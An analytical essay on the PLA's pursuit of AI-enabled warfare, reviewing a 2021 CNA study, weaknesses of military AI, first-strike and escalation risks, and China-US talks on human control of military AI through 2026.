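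The CSET researchers found that the PLA had requested chips designed by the American companies Nvidia and AMD. It had also requested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which the researchers say were trained on American hardware. They argue that looser export controls would make the PLA's work easier. Their argument is compatible with Pollpeter's view of the space program, because a delay can be worth having even if China eventually catches up.

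The US military is slow to field new systems, which makes the advice to use more AI harder to follow. Allen, who had worked at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said that even a finished system that did exactly what he wanted would have taken at least six months to a year to reach troops, because of security and integration reviews. The Chinese deadlines of three to six months are shorter, but they apply mostly to prototypes, and the CSET researchers do not know how long the PLA takes to get a successful one into service. Many of the Chinese requests also require a bidder to have operated for at least three years, which shuts out new companies.

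### Defending American AI

Every AI system the US military adds gives the PLA another target. Pollpeter and Kerrigan report three weaknesses that Chinese writers see in AI: dependence on power and networks, sensitivity to bad data, and inflexibility. They cite only three articles for nearly all of this, but the points are sound and apply to American systems as much as to Chinese ones. Pollpeter and Kerrigan don't explain how to defend the American systems.

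AI needs electricity, networks and command centers, which an enemy can bomb, jam, hack or disable with an electromagnetic pulse. A targeting program in a distant data center is useless to a ship that has lost its satellite link. The defense is spare power, alternative links and software that can run on the ship's own computers. Some of the Chinese experts in Bresnick's study similarly recommend that China build networks that keep working after an enemy has compromised one part.

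Corrupted data is harder to notice, because the system keeps running. Two of the writers call AI "extremely vulnerable to attacks" of this sort, since its users often cannot see how it reached an answer. They add that autonomous weapons may have trouble recognizing disguises and decoys. If an enemy disguises a truck as a missile launcher, the software may identify it as one with high confidence, and the operator may waste a weapon on it. Comparing radar, infrared and ordinary images makes such deception harder, because the disguise has to work in all three.

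Inflexibility here means that AI can solve problems only within a certain range and may respond badly to new weapons or tactics. This was a fair description in 2020. Today's general-purpose models handle a far wider range of problems, but a small program inside a drone may still fail in situations its designers didn't foresee. The US military can reduce the risk by testing systems against opponents who are free to invent new tactics, and by keeping people in practice at the jobs the software has taken over.

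One writer in the 2021 sample expects people to be especially good at this kind of attack. He argues that every weapon has its "Achilles heel" and that human ingenuity will find ways to degrade, control and destroy intelligent weapons.

### Planning from ambitions

Chinese articles and requests describe what people hope to have, so basing US plans on them is open to objection. The same objection applies to the 2021 study, because its evidence is mostly about the benefits that Chinese writers expect. An army can also buy AI that its soldiers do not trust, that fails under jamming, or that was trained on poor data. If American planners assume that every Chinese project will succeed, they may spend heavily to counter weapons that never work.

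Pollpeter and Kerrigan predicted that the PLA would adopt AI before settling how to fight with it, and later evidence supports them. Bresnick wrote in 2024 that the PLA had released no official guidance on its concepts for intelligent warfare, yet PLA offices had published thousands of AI-related requests since the start of 2023. American planners who waited for a published doctrine would have missed this activity.

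But an army that adopts AI early may still use it badly if it lacks a settled doctrine. The reply therefore justifies preparing for a PLA that has adopted AI widely, but not assuming that the AI works as the articles describe.

The objection also matters more for some purchases than for others. Backup power, protected data and realistic testing would be worth paying for even if Chinese AI fell short of expectations, because the PLA can attack American systems by older means. Buying a large stock of interceptors for use against thousands of coordinated drones is riskier. Much of the money would be wasted if the swarms never came, but if the Pentagon waits until it sees a fielded swarm unit, it may not have time to build the defenses.

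Many of China's plans for missiles and satellites became hardware, which is a reason to take its ambitions seriously. But those plans belonged to official programs with years of funding, and a newspaper essay has no such backing. A small procurement request falls somewhere in between. A larger repeat order for the same system would be a sign that a prototype had worked, which is one reason Probasco and colleagues want analysts to keep monitoring open sources. That may become harder because the requests they studied are no longer online.

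## First-strike risks and the prospects for talks with China

Faster targeting would help the PLA most in the opening hours of a war, before American ships had scattered or fired their own missiles. Pollpeter and Kerrigan worried that AI would therefore give China more reason to attack early. This would weaken crisis stability, the condition in which neither side gains by striking first.

### From faster decisions to a first strike

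Chinese writers say informatized warfare mainly sped up the movement of information, and they expect AI to speed up the whole OODA loop, including the decision to attack. A force that can find and hit a target in moments can strike an enemy who is still working out what is happening. One writer, Chong Zhiqiang, calls the ability to strike first the "eternal winning mechanism" of war and expects intelligent warfare to strengthen it.

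Hidden autonomous weapons would add to the advantage of striking first. Another writer points out that they can spread over a wide area and wait in ambush, so a military could put them in place long before it needed them. An underwater drone might lie on the seabed outside a naval base for weeks, then attack ships as they tried to leave.

Some writers also think cheap robots will make war more likely, because a government that starts a war will lose less money and fewer of its own people. Weaker countries might use these weapons to "even the odds" against stronger ones.

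The final step relies on China's declared strategy of active defense. Citing the Pentagon's 2020 report on the Chinese military, Pollpeter and Kerrigan write that this strategy has a strong offensive component that includes first strikes and possibly preemption. They infer that the PLA may try to move first against the United States in an armed conflict. This claim is about how China might fight, not whether it will start a war.

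An example with invented numbers shows why the problem could affect even a government that prefers peace. Suppose it values peace at 100, a war in which it strikes first at 60, and a war in which the enemy strikes first at 20. If the chance of an enemy attack is *p*, waiting is worth 100 − 80*p* on average, so waiting is better than striking if *p* is below one half. Now suppose AI makes a first strike more decisive, so that striking first is worth 80 and being struck first is worth 0. Waiting is then worth 100 − 100*p*, so it is better only if *p* is below one fifth. The government still prefers peace, but it has to be much surer that the enemy won't attack before waiting is the better choice.

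The same reasoning applies to the United States, which is also buying cheap drones and trying to speed up its targeting. Pollpeter and Kerrigan discuss only the PLA's incentive to strike first, but Chinese planners also have to consider whether American forces will. Their fear of an American strike could matter as much as their own hopes for AI.

### Testing the argument

The Chinese evidence for this is thin. Of the four articles cited in the study's passage on first strikes, only two make the claim directly. The other two concern flexible tactics and surprise attacks. That passage attributes the idea to "some writers" and does not mention preemption, but the final chapter uses stronger wording, presenting it as a conclusion of "PRC writers" in general and including preemption. The earlier, narrower wording is closer to the evidence.

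Some writers expect AI to restrain states instead. They compare the destructive power of AI weapons to that of nuclear war, and they think networks will connect societies so closely that an intelligent war would do intolerable damage. Governments would then act to limit it. Pollpeter and Kerrigan cite two articles for this view. They also include one of the two, an ethical review by Zhao and Zhang, among their sources for the claims that AI favors first strikes and makes war cheaper. Zhao and Zhang were probably listing possible effects of AI without committing to one.

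The comparison with nuclear weapons is doubtful for most of the weapons in the articles. A government could use or lose a hundred drones without putting its cities at risk, so fear of destruction would restrain it less.

A better reason to doubt that hidden machines always favor the attacker is that a drone on the seabed can also strike back after an attack. A government confident that its hidden weapons would survive a first strike can wait, much as it can with missile submarines. But if the enemy is likely to find the drones, their owner has a reason to use them before losing them. The effect on stability therefore depends on how well the drones stay hidden, which the Chinese articles cannot show.

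Pollpeter and Kerrigan found no discussion of how a first strike might escalate a war, and they note that other CNA research had found the same gap. Newspaper essays about future technology are weak evidence that PLA planners have ignored the question, which would be alarming if true. An officer studying how Washington would respond to an attack on Guam would be unlikely to publish the findings in *PLA Daily*.

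Other PLA writing stresses strategic and political stability. Pollpeter and Kerrigan contrast this emphasis with descriptions of intelligent warfare as more "daring and risky", but that phrase comes from one writer, discussing unmanned systems that switch roles in combat. Their source for the emphasis on stability is *Managing Conflict*, a 2016 review of PLA writing on escalation control by their CNA colleagues Alison Kaufman and Daniel Hartnett. The review came out before Xi's call for military intelligentization, so it cannot show how the PLA now weighs stability against the advantages of speed.

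After the sample ended, Chinese writers continued to recommend early attacks. CNA's newsletter of December 16, 2021, summarized a *PLA Daily* article that urged officers to train with AI command tools so they could exploit the first opportunity in combat. Another article recommended using several types of drones at sea together against particular targets in first strikes. This advice seems to concern the opening of a battle, and many navies would give similar advice. It reveals little about what China would do in a crisis that had not yet become a war.

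A stronger reason to expect early attacks is the PLA's concept of "multidomain precision warfare". Jacob Stokes, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), described it in *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition* (2024). Under this concept, the PLA would attack the links between American forces, such as satellite communications and supply systems, instead of destroying the forces ship by ship. It would need AI to find the weak links quickly enough.

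Such an attack would probably work best early, before American units had switched to backups or learned to operate without the network. If this concept guides PLA planning, China has a reason to strike first apart from anything argued in newspaper essays, and it would have much the same reason even if it never fielded an autonomous weapon.

### Escalation through AI-enabled command

AI could also cause escalation by making an opponent's decisions harder to understand. In *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* (Nouwens 2025), Meia Nouwens of the International Institute for Strategic Studies argues that the risk of escalation would probably rise if the PLA moved to AI-enabled command and control, because little is understood about how the PLA makes decisions and what data its automated decisions use.

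If Chinese ships suddenly turned toward an American destroyer near Taiwan, its captain could not tell by watching them whether Beijing had ordered the move or a local commander had accepted a program's advice, perhaps based on a faulty radar track. A deliberate threat and a software error might call for opposite responses.

Nouwens adds a political motive. If corruption continues among senior officers, Chinese leaders could turn to AI-enabled command to bypass people whose loyalty they doubt. They might then accept less reliable software than they would for purely military reasons. But PLA researchers regard such systems as a distant prospect and see bias, poor data and a shortage of talent as serious obstacles.

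Autonomous weapons in combat are probably a nearer danger than a computer that decides on nuclear war. Stokes expected the PLA to use AI first to disrupt enemy command systems, then to control weapons and plan battles, and only later, if at all, to make strategic or political decisions. He thought China would hesitate over that last use because the technology was immature and its leaders insist on tight political control, particularly of nuclear weapons. The 2021 sample has a similar compromise, in which people make the large decisions and machines operate more autonomously in combat. A swarm could still sink a ship that nobody in Beijing had chosen to attack, and leaders on both sides would then have to respond.

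Keeping the nuclear decision with a person removes only part of the danger. A president who alone can order a launch may still rely on software to judge whether an attack is under way. If the software is wrong and the president has only minutes to decide, human authority may not help much. Jingdong Yuan's *China and AI-Military Integration* reviews Chinese debates about the benefits and risks of AI in nuclear forces, including command systems and autonomous nuclear weapons. The lack of discussion of escalation in the 2021 sample is therefore poor evidence of what Chinese experts as a whole consider.

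### Ethical concerns and proposals for rules

Pollpeter and Kerrigan recommended talks mainly because of Chinese worries about AI. Ethical issues come up in 11 of the 52 articles. Several writers fear that autonomous weapons will fail to distinguish civilians from soldiers, and point out that machines feel no compassion or guilt. Others worry that operators may become numb to killing and treat a distant war like a video game.

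Responsibility is harder to settle, because a wrongful death could involve programmers, manufacturers, maintainers and commanders. In 2018, Chen Cong proposed assigning it according to what people did. If an air-defense system has to act too fast for people to take part, the developer would be liable. In a mixed team where people make the decisions, they would be responsible for human error. Where AI only gives advice, the commander would be responsible. Under this scheme, however, a commander could escape blame by giving the weapon more freedom.

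Some of the ethical writing also serves as criticism of the United States. One *PLA Daily* article claims that a third of the people killed in recent American drone strikes abroad were civilians. An editor might print such a piece without wanting any limits on Chinese weapons.

Several writers want new international rules but tend not to propose specific ones. Yuan Yi was more specific in *PLA Daily* in October 2019, urging a major power, which he did not name, to be the first to promise not to develop highly automated weapons or use them offensively. Other states would struggle to verify such a promise, because much of a weapon's autonomy is in its software. The promise not to use them "offensively" would also be hard to interpret if it came from a country whose strategy treats attacks as part of defense.

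A more official-sounding proposal came from Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and John Allen, then president of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Their joint article of December 2020 called for criteria for assigning responsibility, some degree of human control and a classification of autonomous weapons. Fu then urged the two governments to begin official negotiations. The article appeared in an American magazine after the end of the sample period, and Fu was no longer in the government. It may show what Chinese diplomats were willing to explore, but it did not commit the PLA to anything.

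Pollpeter and Kerrigan inferred that China was open to discussing how to govern military AI, but they wrote that the restrictions Chinese writers proposed appeared "limited". They thought only that further discussion "could reveal areas of common ground" useful to the United States.

### China's definition of a banned weapon

China's official position gave Pollpeter and Kerrigan reason for caution. In a paper to a UN expert group in April 2018, China supported a ban only on "fully autonomous lethal weapon systems", which the two explain as weapons that operate with no human control. China opposed restrictions on developing AI technology because civilians and companies also use it.

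The maritime article that CNA summarized called for drones that attack ships to act independently if they lost contact with other forces. An officer might assign such a drone a patch of sea, tell it to look for enemy warships and launch it. If the enemy then jammed its radio link, the drone could find a ship, classify it as hostile and sink it without any person having seen the target.

China could argue that this drone falls outside its proposed ban because an officer planned the mission and ordered the launch. The US directive would treat it as an autonomous weapon but would not ban it either. The Chinese ban would clearly cover only weapons that operate with no human control at any stage, and few commanders would want such weapons.

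China addressed military AI more broadly in a position paper in December 2021, two months after the study came out. CNA's newsletter reported that China declared that "relevant weapon systems must be under human control" and that countries should never use military AI to start a war or pursue hegemony. China also defended every country's right to technological progress.

This sounds stricter than the 2018 paper, but the quoted wording leaves unclear which weapons are "relevant" and how much control is enough. The drone's owner could still claim to have controlled it at launch. In 2024 Stokes called China's policy on lethal autonomous weapon systems ambiguous and thought it left China free to field them if the technology matured.

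### What the two governments have agreed

Talks can reduce the danger of war without limiting any weapon. A hotline is a confidence-building measure, a step that lowers the risk of misjudgment. In the invented example above, a hotline might lower *p*, each government's estimate of the chance that the other is about to attack, but it would not change how much a government could gain by striking first. Arms control restricts weapons or their use, so it could reduce that gain, but it requires more trust or better inspection.

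Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024 and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House. The statement fits the common ground that Pollpeter and Kerrigan expected, because most of the Chinese writers wanted people to command at the strategic level. It probably required little of either side. It contains no means of verification and does not cover conventional strikes or the software that warns leaders of an attack.

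In September 2026, China's commerce ministry said the two countries had held their first AI dialogue under their economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, both governments announced a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

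The American and Chinese public statements, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026), had nearly identical wording. The main difference was that the Americans used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and the Chinese kept "AI". But Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

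The channel is a confidence-building measure that could help if, for instance, a Chinese drone attacked an American ship because of a software fault and Beijing wanted to explain before the United States retaliated. It would help only if someone with access to military information answered quickly. There is some doubt that this would happen, because the dialogue began in trade talks and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took the leading role in creating the channel. Neither government's published wording commits the dialogue to discussing weapons, so it fits only part of what the 2021 study recommended.

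The two militaries also agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis prevention and communication "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention* (2026). By mid-November, disagreements within the US administration were slowing the talks, according to a Russian report by Tserkovny (2026) that cited the South China Morning Post. The memorandum could do more for crisis stability than the AI dialogue, even if it never mentioned AI, because it would connect the people who command the ships and aircraft.

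Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November 2026. Bessent said afterward that they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side had explained how the agreement would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

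Bessent also described the agreement in two different ways. He first referred to "any military decisions", which might require a person to approve each target, but then said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A general could satisfy the second version by ordering an attack and letting a swarm choose the targets. The ship-hunting drone would also satisfy it if an officer had ordered the operation. Most of the Chinese writers in the 2021 sample already accepted something close to the second version, so it is a likely point of agreement, but it would change little about how either military fights. Unless the two governments publish an agreed text, neither could easily show that the other had broken the promise.

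Pollpeter does not appear to have commented publicly on these agreements, so the comparison with his study does not represent his view of them.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva for more than a decade without agreeing on binding rules, and the United States has generally preferred nonbinding commitments. The Chinese writers generally want international rules but don't propose specific limits, so a treaty's drafters would have to supply them. If the treaty used China's 2018 definition of autonomous weapons, both countries could sign it and keep building drones that choose their own targets.
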